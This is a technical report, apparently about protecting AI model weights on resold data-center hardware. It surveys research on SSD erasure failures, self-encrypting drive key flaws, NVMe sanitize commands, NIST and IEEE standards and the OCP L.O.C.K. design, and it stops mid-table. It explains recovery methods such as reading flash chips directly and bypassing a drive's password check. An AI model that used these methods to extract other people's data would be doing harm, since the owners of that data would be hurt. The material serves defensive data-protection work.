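Vincent (2026) reports in *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* that Linda Li of the disposal company Re-Teck argues operators should plan for AI hardware's next use before they first deploy it. Li is concerned about valuable equipment sitting idle, and her company would benefit from such planning. But the advice is also good for security, because an operator that knows from the start which drives may hold weights has much less to do when a buyer appears.

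### What a buyer of the racks could find

Drives in the compute servers would matter most. Nvidia built the DGX A100 with solid-state drives for the operating system and more for data. Unless someone had removed the drives or sanitized them properly, a buyer might find complete models, checkpoints, training data and crash dumps.

A technician clearing a server can miss some of its drives, because they aren't all in one place. Crawford (2021) repeats a story about someone who "sanitized" a server and sold it with several drives still inside, not realizing that the manufacturer had put extra drive bays at the back. The story is second-hand but plausible. A technician who empties only the front bays could also miss the boot drives, which are often small cards plugged into the motherboard.

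**The management servers** probably never held weights, but they may well hold user accounts, login keys and the addresses of storage systems. A buyer could use these only if the old owner still ran the same storage and hadn't changed its credentials. An operator that replaces its GPUs every few years may well keep the same storage.

**Main memory** in one compute server could have held a whole trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, but it is DRAM, so it would have lost its contents long before the racks arrived. The GPUs in a rack's four compute servers have 1.28 TB of memory in total, enough for one copy of the same model, but this memory also loses its contents without power. A GPU board also has some small chips that keep firmware and settings without power, but a buyer is unlikely to find weights there.

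**Network cards and remote-management controllers** keep their settings when the power is off. A buyer might learn the old network's layout from them, and perhaps get an administrator password. If the sale included switches, they could hold more, as the routers in ESET's study did.

A buyer would get the server's **security chip** (TPM) together with any encrypted drives whose keys it holds. Some servers use the TPM to unlock their drives automatically at startup, so a buyer could switch one on and would only need to get past the login screen.

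We can't estimate from the second-hand studies how likely any of this is. A company with 9,600 GPUs is more likely to have a wiping procedure than someone selling a home computer, and professional resellers often wipe drives themselves. But all the racks may come from one owner and pass through one dealer, so a bad procedure would affect every server. Even a good procedure could miss a few drives. If each of the cluster's 2,100 servers had two drives and wiping missed one drive in a thousand, about four drives would reach the buyer with data on them.

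Older weights do less damage if they leak, and a model from the A100's early years would be worth little today. But an A100 that ran until this autumn could have served a much newer model, though probably not one of the largest, because it has only 40 GB of memory. Used H100s are more of a concern because operators still rely on them and could sell a server within weeks of its last job.

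## Tests of whether solid-state drives really erase

An operator that wipes its drives before selling a cluster depends on each drive to carry out the erase command. A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data in flash chips that the wiping software can't access directly, so the software can't check what they still contain. At the University of California, San Diego, Wei, Grupp and colleagues tried to erase 12 drives and then read the chips directly (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, 2011). Some of the drives kept part or all of their data. Newer drives have better erase commands, but there is little public evidence of how well they work.

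### How flash keeps old data

A flash chip stores bits as electric charge trapped in cells. The drive reads and writes these cells in groups called pages, but it can erase them only in much larger groups called blocks. In recent chips, a page typically holds 16 kB and a block contains hundreds of pages, according to the Colorado State University dissertation *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory* (Buddhanoy, 2026). Writing can turn a 1 into a 0, but the drive has to erase the whole block to turn any 0 back into a 1.

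A drive therefore can't overwrite a page in place. When a computer saves new data to an address it has used before, the drive writes the data to an empty page instead. Firmware called the flash translation layer then updates a map that links the computer's addresses to physical pages. The computer can no longer reach the old page, but its contents stay in the chip until the drive erases the block. That can take a long time, because the block may also contain current data. The drive would have to copy that data elsewhere first, which slows it down and wears out the chips.

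Manufacturers rated most of the two-bit-per-cell chips in the 2011 study for 5,000 or 10,000 erasures. The translation layer spreads writes across blocks so that a few busy ones don't fail early, a practice called wear leveling. When a block becomes unreliable, the drive retires it and uses a spare. The retired block may still hold data, and ordinary writes never reach it again.

The spare blocks come from over-provisioned space, which is capacity reserved for the drive's internal use. The 2011 drives had 6 to 25% more flash than advertised. Wei and colleagues saved 1,000 small files to a drive, took it apart and found up to 16 old copies of some files. A server that replaces a checkpoint on its local drive every half hour could also leave parts of many versions behind.

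### The 2011 experiment

To make leftover data easy to recognize, the researchers filled each drive with 88-byte patterns that included a serial number and a checksum. They then applied an erase method, dismantled the drive and read its chips with a custom circuit board that bypassed the translation layer. The board cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200, so an attacker could have done the same without an intelligence service's budget.

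Eight of the 12 drives supported the erase command that was then standard for drives on the ATA interface. The results were mixed:

- Four drives erased everything.
- Two had a bug that made them erase only the first address unless someone had recently reset the firmware. They did at least return an error.
- One encrypted its data, so the team couldn't tell whether it had destroyed the key.
- One returned a success message and kept all its data. A computer could still open its file system.

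An owner who trusted that success message would have sold the last drive with all its data still on it, although trying to read a file would have exposed the problem. The four successes are also slightly uncertain, because the paper elsewhere lists three of the same drives as encrypting their data, and the team couldn't have recognized its patterns on those. It may instead have checked that every bit was a 1, as in a freshly erased chip.

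The team also overwrote the entire contents of the eight drives that didn't encrypt. Two passes removed all the old data from most of them. A single pass can miss data because the drive may put all the new data in other blocks and leave some old ones untouched, while a second pass forces it to reuse more of them. But one drive still had about 1 GB of old data, or 1%, after 20 passes. On another, a commercial four-pass tool removed everything if the team had filled the drive in order, but left one pattern behind if they had filled it in random order. An operator wiping a used drive wouldn't know which case applied.

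The data used to overwrite a drive can matter too. Some drives compress data, so a long run of zeros takes up very little flash and displaces very little old data. Random data avoids this problem.

Erasing individual files worked much worse. The researchers overwrote 1 GB files using government protocols and commercial tools, and no method succeeded every time. They reported that 4 to 75% of a file's contents survived on the SSDs, although some runs left as little as 0.01%. Overwriting all the free space 100 times didn't help much either. On one SSD, 79 to 87% of the deleted data survived.

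Overwriting a whole SSD twice with software usually worked in 2011, so *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025), a survey of later research, goes too far in describing software overwriting on SSDs as ineffective. The description is about right for single files. An operator therefore can't rely on a file-shredding program to remove one checkpoint from a drive that stays in use. The operator has to erase the whole drive, or encrypt each checkpoint with its own key and destroy that key.

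### What could remain on a 7.68 TB drive

The data drive in Nvidia's DGX Station A100 has an advertised capacity of 7.68 TB. If it contains 7% more flash than that, which is near the bottom of the 2011 range, the extra flash comes to 538 GB. One full overwrite with random data writes 7.68 TB to the drive, so at most 538 GB of old data can remain. The real amount should be smaller, because the drive uses some of its spare space for its own records and keeps some blocks erased for new writes.

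Retired blocks are harder to estimate because their number depends on the drive's age and quality. If the drive had retired 0.1% of its flash during use, those blocks could hold about 8 GB of old data, and at 1% they could hold 82 GB. (Blocks that the factory marked as bad never held user data.) Retired blocks are part of the 538 GB, but unlike the rest of it, they keep their contents however many times the owner overwrites the drive.

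The table compares these amounts with a training checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters. At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint takes up 980 GB.

| Where old data could remain | Amount | Compared with a 980 GB checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All spare flash, after one overwrite | Up to 538 GB | 55% |
| A drive as bad as the worst in 2011, after 20 overwrites | 77 GB | 8% |
| Retired blocks, if they are 1% of the flash | Up to 82 GB | 8% |
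| Retired blocks, if they are 0.1% of the flash | Up to 8 GB | 0.8% |

On a drive that had stored many checkpoints, the leftover data would probably be scattered pieces from different points in training. The finished weights of the same model are more worrying because, at two bytes per parameter, they take up only 140 GB, so the whole file could in principle survive a single overwrite. A second overwrite would make that very unlikely on most drives.

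### The Format and Sanitize commands

Most data-center SSDs now use an interface called NVMe, which has two commands for erasing data. *How do you securely erase data on an NVMe SSD?*, from NVM Express, the industry group that writes the specification, describes one of them, **Format**. It prepares a drive for use and can erase it at the same time, either by physically erasing the flash or by changing the encryption key.

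**Sanitize** is only for erasing. Arch Linux's manual for the command lists three methods: erasing the blocks, overwriting them and destroying the encryption key. Sanitize also clears data that Format may leave in the drive's caches and buffers. If the drive is reset partway through, it resumes erasing automatically, so a power cut shouldn't leave a partly erased drive that appears fully erased.

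The drive also blocks all reads and writes from the start of a purge until the purge succeeds, according to Suhler (2024) in *Storage Sanitization*. Suhler works for the drive maker Kioxia and chairs the IEEE working group on storage security. If Sanitize fails in its restricted mode, the drive enters a "Restricted Failure State", according to ManKier's *nvme_sanitize_ssi*, a programmer's reference page. Provided that the firmware detects the failure, this is a big improvement on the 2011 drive that returned a success message but kept all its data.

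Not every drive supports Sanitize. *NVMe Sanitize*, a guide to the command, describes a buyer who chose a drive advertised as following version 1.3 of the specification, which introduced Sanitize, and then discovered that the feature was optional. *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support*, a forum thread of owners' reports, includes a Corsair drive that supports Format but none of the three Sanitize methods, and a Samsung 990 PRO that supports block erasure and key destruction but not overwriting. These are consumer models, and data-center drives are probably more likely to support Sanitize, since large buyers can insist on it. But an operator should check before it buys the drives, because it may not be able to add the command later.

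### Checking that the command worked

After a block erase, an ordinary read often can't confirm that the data is gone. Drives store error-correction data with each page, and erasing makes it invalid, so the drive returns an error instead of the cells' contents. *Forensic Issues and Techniques to Improve Security in SSD* (2021) noted a growing demand for a command to verify deletion.

Drives that support a new NVMe feature can enter a verification state after a successful Sanitize. In this state, a drive returns the contents of its cells despite errors. Suhler notes that the drive may return different data each time someone reads the same location, which stops outsiders from working out how reliable the maker's chips are. An auditor can still look for recognizable old data, but the reads go through the drive's own controller and seem to use ordinary addresses, so they may not cover retired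 blocks.

The surest check is still to read every physical block, as the San Diego team did. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) rejects this as a routine method because it takes far too much time and money. Removing the chips also usually ruins the drive, so an operator can't test the drives it wants to resell. It can sacrifice a few drives of each model instead, but it would need to repeat the test for each firmware version, since the erase command is part of the firmware.

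Ontrack sells a version of this test. It fills a drive with known patterns, lets the client erase it and then looks for the patterns, first through the normal interface and then in the chips. In its 2018 Flash Memory Summit slides, the company concluded that proper verification requires removing the chips. Ontrack profits from that advice, but the 2011 results support it.

Micron, which makes SSDs, hired the same company, then called Kroll Ontrack, to check the Sanitize function in Micron's software. Micron reported that the function removes all user and system data. It also acknowledged that some drives on the market in 2011 failed to erase data. The result is encouraging, but Micron paid for the test and had products to sell.

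SSDs still have firmware problems. Intel disclosed that some of its SSDs failed to remove sensitive information before reuse, which could let someone with physical access and no password obtain it. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-33082* (2022), an entry in a Spanish government agency's vulnerability database, lists data-center models among the affected drives. Intel didn't specify which erase command was at fault, if any. The flaw's severity score was only 4.6 out of 10, partly because the scoring system gives lower scores to flaws that require physical access. Anyone who buys a retired drive has that access, so the low score offers little reassurance.

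No published study seems to have repeated the 2011 test on a range of NVMe drives. In 2024 Suhler's working group was exploring a certification program for erasure, but *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, January 2026) still listed what counts as "proof" of sanitization as an open question. An operator that wants evidence about its own drives will probably have to pay for the test.

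### Traces in erased cells

Even a drive that erases every block may leave faint traces of old data, because an erased cell's exact charge can depend on what it held before. Wei and colleagues mentioned this possibility but didn't test it. They also proposed scrubbing, in which the drive erases a single page by turning every remaining 1 into a 0. Hasan and Ray, in *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage*, later recovered some or all of the data from scrubbed pages.

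Buddhanoy found that traces can survive a block erase too. Buddhanoy stored a picture on bare flash chips without encryption, heated the chips to imitate long storage, erased the blocks and measured how much of the picture was recoverable. In chips that store one bit per cell, 70 to 80% of the recovered bits matched the original. For one of the two pages stored in two-bit cells, about 65% matched. In one type of chip, a picture was still recognizable after five more rounds of erasing and rewriting with random data.

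The dissertation calls these percentages the share of data recovered, which makes the result sound worse than it is, because random guessing would get about 50% of the bits right. A picture is still recognizable with a fifth of its bits wrong, but a model probably wouldn't run. If each bit has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, only about 17% of one-byte weights would be intact (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and the thief couldn't tell which ones. If the chance is 65%, only about 3% of the weights would be intact.

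Someone with many erased drives that had held the same finished model could compare the data recovered from them and correct some of the errors, though nobody seems to have tried it. Most data-center drives store at least three bits per cell, and Buddhanoy left those for future work. For now, recovery from erased drives looks like a concern for owners who expect an intelligence service to collect their old drives. Encryption would be a strong defense, because a few wrong bits in encrypted data garble the data around them during decryption.

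### Drives that no longer respond

A failed drive is the hardest to erase, because Format, Sanitize and overwriting all need a working controller. If the controller dies or the firmware won't start, the drive accepts no commands, but its flash chips may be healthy and still hold data that the owner could reasonably assume is lost. According to Ontrack's slides for the Flash Memory Summit, reading the chips directly is the only way to recover the data after some SSD failures.

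Waiting for the data to fade won't solve the problem either. Wei and colleagues report that manufacturers guaranteed new flash would keep data for at least ten years, although that period shortens as the chips wear.

Degaussing can erase dead hard disks, but flash doesn't store data magnetically. The San Diego team put seven flash chips through a degausser that could thoroughly erase hard disks, and all seven kept their data. An operator that degausses a mixed bin of dead drives would erase the hard disks but could send out the SSDs with their data still readable.

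Some drives fail only partway, like the read-only SSDs at Meta. A drive that locks itself after a failed Sanitize keeps its data safer from a casual buyer, but the owner can't tell how much it erased, and a laboratory could still read the chips. Suhler notes that an organization may require destruction in that case.

A manufacturer's engineers may also be able to repair a drive that no longer works for its owner, by reloading the firmware or replacing a faulty part. This makes a warranty return riskier than the drive's condition suggests.

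A drive's memory chips can also be reused in another product. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Lost Data*, examined 614 cheap USB drives sold as new and recovered user data from 75 of them (12%). They bought 500 of the drives from ten suppliers on Alibaba, for $2 to $4 each. Recyclers had most likely removed the memory chips from discarded electronics, such as phones and smart TVs, and sold them to the drives' manufacturers. Apart from the leftover data, nothing about a drive reliably showed whether its chip was second-hand. The study didn't cover chips from data-center SSDs, but it shows that scrapping a device doesn't necessarily destroy its memory chips, and that the next manufacturer may not erase them.

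The owner of a failed drive can destroy the chips, or rely on encryption if it was on from the drive's first day in service. But once a self-encrypting drive stops responding, the owner can't make it destroy its encryption key.

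## Self-encrypting drives and erasure by destroying the key

A working self-encrypting drive can make everything it holds unreadable in a fraction of a second by destroying its key. This is called cryptographic erase. It is much faster than overwriting and covers the flash that overwriting can't reach. But it works only if the drive encrypted all the data properly and then destroyed every copy of the key. In 2018 two researchers reported serious mistakes in how several popular drives handled their keys, and owners still have few ways to check their own drives.

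### How the keys work

A self-encrypting drive normally uses two keys:

1. The drive generates a random **media key**. An encryption circuit in the drive uses it to encrypt everything on the way to the flash and decrypt it on the way back.
2. If the owner sets a password, the drive derives a second key from it and encrypts the media key with that. This is called wrapping, and a well-designed drive then stores only the wrapped copy.
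3. At startup the server supplies the password. The drive unwraps the media key and keeps it in its working memory until the power goes off.
4. To erase the data, the drive generates a new media key and destroys the old one.

An owner can change the password without re-encrypting terabytes of data, because the drive only has to wrap the media key again.

The password is optional, though. Without one, the drive still encrypts everything, but it decrypts the data for anyone who plugs it in. If such a drive fails and goes back to the manufacturer, an engineer who gets it running again can read it. So if an inventory lists a lost drive only as "self-encrypting", the operator can't tell whether its data is safe.

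Cryptographic erase works on over-provisioned space and retired blocks because data passes through the drive's encryption circuit before it is written to any part of the flash. The old data stays where it was, but the key needed to decrypt it no longer exists. This is also faster than overwriting, which would take more than an hour for a 7.68 TB drive at 2 GB per second.

A drive may leave a few areas unencrypted. In the July 2025 draft of NIST's guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard give a sample manufacturer's statement for an imaginary drive that doesn't encrypt its device logs and keeps them after the erase. Logs are unlikely to contain weights, but an owner should ask what else is in the unencrypted areas.

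Some drives can also erase part of their contents. Opal, a widely used standard for self-encrypting drives, lets the owner divide a drive into ranges with separate media keys. A cloud company could then erase one customer's range without erasing the others. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the whole drive where possible, because data may have ended up outside its intended range.

### Flaws in nine drives

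Meijer and van Gastel, in *Self-encrypting deception*, examined the firmware of drives from Crucial, Samsung and SanDisk, which made roughly 60% of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018. The researchers notified Crucial and Samsung in early 2018, announced their findings that November and published the full paper in 2019. They assumed the attacker has a switched-off drive and the owner won't reveal the password. Someone who receives a failed or stolen drive is in much the same position.

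| Drive | Main fault | Researchers' verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | Media key didn't depend on the password | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | Kept copies of a master key under a blank password | Compromised |
| SanDisk X600 | Kept a similar copy in most configurations | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Media key didn't depend on the password in one mode | Depends on the settings |
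| Samsung 950 PRO | Same fault, in a mode that few owners probably use | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3 and T5 (portable) | Media key didn't depend on the password | Compromised |

The MX100 had the simplest version of the problem. Its firmware compared the entered password with a stored value and unlocked the drive if they matched, but it never used the password to unwrap the media key. Everything needed to decrypt the data was therefore already on the drive. The researchers altered the password check so that the drive accepted any password, without exploiting any flaw in the encryption algorithm.

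Crucial improved the design in the MX300, which used the password to unwrap a master key that in turn unwrapped the media keys. But when BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, set up the drive, the firmware also stored the master key in 18 spare slots protected by an all-zero password, so an attacker who could run their own code on the drive didn't need the owner's password.

The SanDisk drive kept a similar spare copy to open ranges without a password. It deleted the copy only if the owner protected the whole drive as a single range through Opal. The researchers thought the data was likely secure in that configuration. Two owners of the same model could therefore have very different protection without noticing any difference in use.

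A new drive stores its media key without password protection. When the owner sets a password, the drive saves a password-protected copy, but wear leveling may put that copy in a different part of the flash and leave the unprotected one behind. Meijer and van Gastel recovered data from a Samsung 840 EVO this way. The drive used a new location about once in 20 times it saved its keys, and about a week of ordinary office use then overwrote the old copy, so they considered the attack mostly theoretical. Samsung told them that its drives kept the keys at a fixed location from the 850 EVO onward.

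The risk could be greater when an owner erases a drive to get rid of it, because the owner then unplugs it and no further use overwrites the old media key. If the erase command saved the new key in the same way, the old one would survive about 5% of the time. The paper doesn't establish whether the 840 EVO cleared old copies during an erase. SanDisk's X600 did clear them when it deleted its spare master key, so a manufacturer can prevent this.

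Most of the other flaws matter less once a drive's owner has properly erased it. Even an MX100 could make its data unreadable by destroying the media key, because bypassing the faulty password check would then no longer expose the data. The flaws matter most for drives that leave without being erased because they died, someone stole them, or a technician missed them.

Many of the people affected had never chosen to rely on their drives' encryption, because BitLocker by default turned off its own encryption whenever a drive reported that it could encrypt data itself. Microsoft published instructions in 2018 for making BitLocker encrypt in software. It then changed the default in a preview of the next Windows 10 release, according to Meijer and van Gastel. A new default usually applies only to drives set up afterward, so administrators would still have had to check the older ones.

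Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung updated the two portable models but advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption.

None of the nine was a data-center model, so the study doesn't show how common such faults are in AI servers. The researchers didn't test Seagate's drives. According to CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, Seagate stated in 2019 that its certified self-encrypting drives had protections against these attacks. Data-center drives may well be better, since their buyers ask harder questions, but the causes Meijer and van Gastel identified weren't specific to cheap drives. Opal requires support for many passwords and ranges, and its publisher provided no reference implementation, so each manufacturer had to design its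 own way of handling the keys. The compliance tests checked only whether a drive responded correctly to commands. An MX100 would presumably have done well on those tests, because it refused a wrong password.

### NIST's conditions for trusting it

Chandramouli and Hibbard accept cryptographic erase as a form of purge only under certain conditions. Purge is the level of sanitization meant to prevent data recovery even with laboratory techniques.

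**Encryption has to be on before the first sensitive data arrives.** If the owner turned it on later, or doesn't know when it was turned on, the draft advises against relying on cryptographic erase unless the owner sanitized the drive before enabling encryption. Morgan Stanley's branch servers would not have met this condition. A self-encrypting drive meets it more easily because nobody can turn its encryption off.

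**The key has to be random.** A 256-bit key is still easy to guess if the drive generated it from too little randomness. With only 40 unpredictable bits, an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly one trillion possible keys within hours. Meijer and van Gastel found hardware random-number generators in the drives whose firmware they could study, and reported no weakness in how those drives generated keys.

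**The drive has to destroy every copy of the key.** It can destroy the wrapping key instead of the media key, but only if no other copy of the media key exists. Chandramouli and Hibbard want manufacturers to explain what happens to the earlier copy each time the drive wraps the key again, which the 840 EVO mishandled. They also want manufacturers to explain what the drive reports if it can't erase a place where it kept a key. In their sample statement, an imaginary drive tries to rewrite a defective location and then reports success if everything else went well, so it could report success while the old key is still there.

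**An independent laboratory should have tested the encryption.** The draft tells users to rely only on modules validated under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software, and federal agencies must do so. Validation applies only to particular versions of a product, so an operator needs to check that its drives run the firmware the laboratory tested.

**Copies of the key outside the drive can undo the erasure.** Companies often back up keys so they don't lose data when a server breaks, or deposit them with a separate service (escrow). Suppose an operator sells 500 drives after a cryptographic erase but leaves the keys in a backup. Anyone who later steals the backup can decrypt any of those drives they obtain. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase when keys have been backed up or escrowed, unless the organization is highly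 confident about where the copies are and how it manages them. The final version of their document clarifies when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable.

An owner can check some of this, such as the date encryption was turned on and the list of key backups. The rest depends mainly on what the manufacturer discloses. Hibbard works for Samsung Semiconductor, which makes drives, but the draft states that users may find it "difficult or impossible" to know how a drive carries out an erase command.

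Reading a drive after a cryptographic erase doesn't show whether the old key was destroyed. If the erase succeeded, the drive may decrypt the old data with the new key and return nonsense. It would return the same nonsense if it had switched to a new key but left the old one somewhere in its flash memory.

### Whether destroying the key is enough

Large data-center operators destroy retired drives by default, which creates waste, costs money and keeps usable drives off the second-hand market. Huffman and Prewitt (2024), in *OCP L.O.C.K*, a set of slides from Google and Microsoft, point out that if any part of a drive can't be overwritten, the erasure has failed and the owner must destroy the drive. They propose cryptographic erase, which means encrypting everything and then destroying the key.

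A cloud company's customer can't shred the drives that hold its data, and Chandramouli and Hibbard say that cryptographic erase may be the only workable way to purge that data. An AI developer that trains on rented machines is in this position, but it can still control the erasure if it encrypts its checkpoints itself and keeps the keys.

The main objection is that the owner has to trust firmware that outsiders can't readily inspect. Meijer and van Gastel had to reverse-engineer each manufacturer's code to find flaws in drives that had been on sale for years. They argue that manufacturers should publish their key-handling designs and code, and that people who depend on a drive's encryption should add software encryption. Huffman and Prewitt largely agree, and say that manufacturers' designs vary in quality, audits are a chore and repairs after deployment are "herculean".

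Block erase also depends on the drive's firmware, so that dependence isn't a reason to prefer it to cryptographic erase. The methods differ in how much data a failure leaves behind. A faulty overwrite or block erase might leave scattered pieces of a checkpoint, which a thief might not be able to do much with. If a cryptographic erase leaves one copy of the key, the entire model is still intact on the drive. The thief can also take as long as they like to look for the key, although the weights will probably lose value in the meantime.

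An operator can reduce this risk by destroying the key and then having the drive erase its blocks. If the key survives, there should be little left to decrypt. If the block erase misses some blocks, they will hold only encrypted data. Chandramouli and Hibbard allow for combining methods. They also suggest a cryptographic erase before a drive travels to a sanitization facility, which would limit the damage if it disappeared on the way. But the same firmware carries out both erasures, so a bad enough bug could defeat both. Encrypting the data outside the drive gives the owner more independent protection.

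### Encrypting on the server instead

The server can encrypt data before sending it to the drive. The drive then stores only encrypted data and never needs the key. The operator can send back a failed drive even if it no longer responds to commands, and an engineer who repairs it will find nothing readable. To erase a working drive, the operator destroys the key on its own equipment.

Huffman and Prewitt describe a middle option in which the drive encrypts the data but the owner keeps a strong password elsewhere, for example in the server's TPM. This also protects the data on a drive that has failed, as long as the manufacturer has properly tied the media key to the password.

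| What happens | Drive encrypts, no password | Drive encrypts, password kept in the server | Server encrypts, key kept in the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working drive leaves without an erase | Anyone can read it | Safe if the drive's design is sound | Safe |
| A dead drive goes back to its manufacturer | Readable if someone repairs it | Safe if the drive's design is sound | Safe |
| The whole server is sold without an erase | Anyone can read it | The server may unlock it for the buyer | The server may unlock it for the buyer |
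| What the owner has to trust | Drive firmware | Drive firmware and password storage | Encryption software and key storage |

The last column assumes that the key stays off the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that software encryption products typically store their keys in the file system or elsewhere on the same drive. The products usually wrap those keys with a password, but a weak password is easy to guess. Wear leveling may also preserve old copies of a wrapped key. An operator avoids both problems by fetching the key from a separate key server at startup and never writing it to the drive.

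Self-encrypting drives used to be clearly faster than encryption on the server, but Meijer and van Gastel argue that they no longer are, because ordinary server processors now have built-in instructions for encryption. An operator would still want to measure how much server-side encryption slows its own checkpoints, since hundreds of GPUs may be waiting while a server writes one. Server-side encryption also puts the key in the server's main memory, where malicious software or someone with access to the running machine might read it. Self-encrypting drives avoid this problem less often than their makers have suggested, because the software that unlocks the drive commonly keeps a secret in the same memory so that it can unlock the drive again after the computer sleeps.

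For data that a server needs only while it is running, such as swap space or a temporary copy of the weights, the server can generate a new key each time it starts and never save it. Shutting the server down then erases the data, even if nobody wipes the drive, but the server has to fetch the weights over the network again after every restart.

If the server gives each checkpoint its own key, someone has to manage thousands of keys. If they lose a key while its checkpoint is still needed, the checkpoint is gone, and if they forget to delete a key, its checkpoint is still readable.

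An operator can use both kinds of encryption. A self-encrypting drive encrypts its data anyway, so adding server encryption doesn't slow the drive, and a thief would have to defeat both. Using both seems a sensible default for drives that hold weights.

### L.O.C.K., an open design for drive keys

Google, Microsoft and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm have tried to make cryptographic erase more trustworthy with a design built into the drive, called L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management). They developed it through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs. In the specification, OCP (2025) explains that cloud providers destroy drives by default because they don't generally trust cryptographic erase, and cites Meijer and van Gastel's study as the reason.

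Huffman and Prewitt describe three weaknesses that the designers wanted to avoid. In the first, the drive stores its media key unprotected and only compares the password with a stored value, as the MX100 did. In the second, the drive wraps the media key but stores the secret that unwraps it alongside. In the third, the drive ties the keys to the password correctly, but an attacker can extract them through a debugging port or by disturbing the chip while it runs.

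L.O.C.K. moves the media keys out of reach of the drive's main firmware. A separate block in the drive's controller chip generates the keys and loads them straight into the encryption circuit, so a bug in the main firmware shouldn't reveal them, even to an attacker who can run their own code on a stolen drive. The block is part of Caliptra, an open-source security design that Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia started in 2022.

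To unlock a media key, the block needs several secrets at once:

- a **hard epoch key**, which it derives partly from a random number stored in fuses, tiny elements in the chip that can change only once;
- a **soft epoch key**, which the drive keeps in flash;
- a key that the data's owner controls, typically through a password;
- optionally, one or more access keys from outside, which the drive never stores permanently.

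Destroying either epoch key erases the whole drive. To destroy the hard epoch key, the drive blows every fuse that held the random number. Fuses have no wear leveling and no spare copies, and OCP considers it highly difficult to recover a secret from blown fuses. This addresses the weakness in the 840 EVO. The outside access keys help protect data on dead drives, because a drive returned to its manufacturer leaves without a key needed for decryption.

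The specification requires between four and 16 sets of fuses, so a drive gets at most 16 of these hard erases. After that, the owner can permanently switch it to a mode that uses a fixed value instead of the random number. The drive remains usable, but routine erasure then depends on the soft key in flash. Sixteen hard erases should be enough for a drive that changes owners a few times, but an operator that did one between customers every time could run out.

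L.O.C.K. also gives the owner some evidence that the erase happened. The drive can produce a signed report on whether its epoch keys exist, and it won't accept user data without them. *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025) describes this as cryptographic proof of whether the drive contains user data. An operator could collect a report for every serial number before the drives leave, which would be much better evidence than a contractor's certificate.

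The proof still depends on parts that the manufacturer builds. The main firmware controls when the epoch keys are destroyed, and it has to clear old media keys from the encryption circuit when it destroys the soft epoch key. It also supplies the random numbers behind the epoch keys, and OCP acknowledges that the erase can't work if those are predictable. The manufacturer also designs the encryption circuit. If the circuit failed to encrypt some of the data, even an accurate report about the keys would be misleading. OCP expects an independent security review of how the manufacturer has integrated L.O.C.K. into each product, so the proof also depends on the quality of that review.

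Caliptra's openness should help with the rest, because anyone can look for the kind of mistake that Meijer and van Gastel had to find in closed firmware. Bryankel (2025) explains in *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post, that the project publishes its code, tests and validation results, and that outside firms check parts of the design mathematically. But an owner still can't easily confirm that the chip in a particular drive matches the published design.

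L.O.C.K. went from version 0.5 in 2024 to version 0.8.1 in 2025, according to SNIA (2025), a storage industry association. OCP released version 1.0 in September 2025, and the following month Microsoft announced Caliptra 2.1, which implements it. Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in their storage products, according to the specification. A conference session in April 2026 covered adding quantum-resistant key exchange (ICMC, *Adams Bridge ML-KEM Integration for Post-Quantum OCP LOCK in Caliptra*, 2026).

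Certification is still in progress. CHIPS Alliance (2026), which hosts the Caliptra project, announced that Samsung engineers would speak in October 2026 about the gaps between L.O.C.K. and the FIPS requirements and how to close them. L.O.C.K. also conflicts with a requirement for encrypted drives in Common Criteria, an international security certification. When a server supplies its own media keys, L.O.C.K. mixes each one with a secret inside the drive so that the drive can later make the data unreadable by destroying that secret. The requirement doesn't currently allow this mixing, so a manufacturer that wants the certification may have to omit it.

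It isn't clear whether anyone was selling a drive with L.O.C.K. by early December 2026. Operators can't add it to the drives they already have, because it needs its own circuits and fuses in the controller chip. Drives that AI companies retire over the next few years will therefore mostly depend on the manufacturers' own key handling, unless the servers encrypted the data first.

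## The sanitization standards: NIST SP 800-88 and IEEE 2883

Owners who can't inspect a drive's firmware usually rely on published standards for erasing it. The two that matter most for data-center equipment are NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) and IEEE 2883, from the engineering association IEEE. The NIST guide explains how an organization should decide what to erase and how thoroughly, while IEEE 2883 specifies which commands and physical methods are good enough for each kind of storage. The NIST guide had its own tables of methods until September 2025, when NIST removed them and referred readers to IEEE 2883 and other standards.

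### From repeated overwriting to NIST's guide

People used to erase hard drives by overwriting them several times with set patterns, often following a US Defense Department manual, DoD 5220.22-M. Chandramouli and Hibbard report that the number of passes ranged from one to 39, and they advise against multiple passes because they add very little protection. Making 39 passes over a 7.68 TB drive would also take almost two days at 2 GB per second. On solid-state drives, extra passes may still miss hidden areas, as the San Diego tests showed.

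NIST published the first edition of its guide in September 2006 and Revision 1 in December 2014. Revision 1 included tables of methods for each type of device, which gradually went out of date. Hatfield (2022), in *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage*, notes that NVMe drives had since gained their Sanitize command, hard disks used new recording techniques, and many more products had storage built in. Hatfield, an engineer at the drive maker Seagate, edited the IEEE standard, which provided up-to-date methods in 2022. NIST published Revision 2 in 2025.

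### What each grade should defeat

Both standards use the same three grades of sanitization, though IEEE calls the third one "destruct".

| Grade | Typical methods | Who should be unable to recover the data | The device afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | One ordinary overwrite, or a factory reset | Someone using simple tools through the normal interface | Usable |
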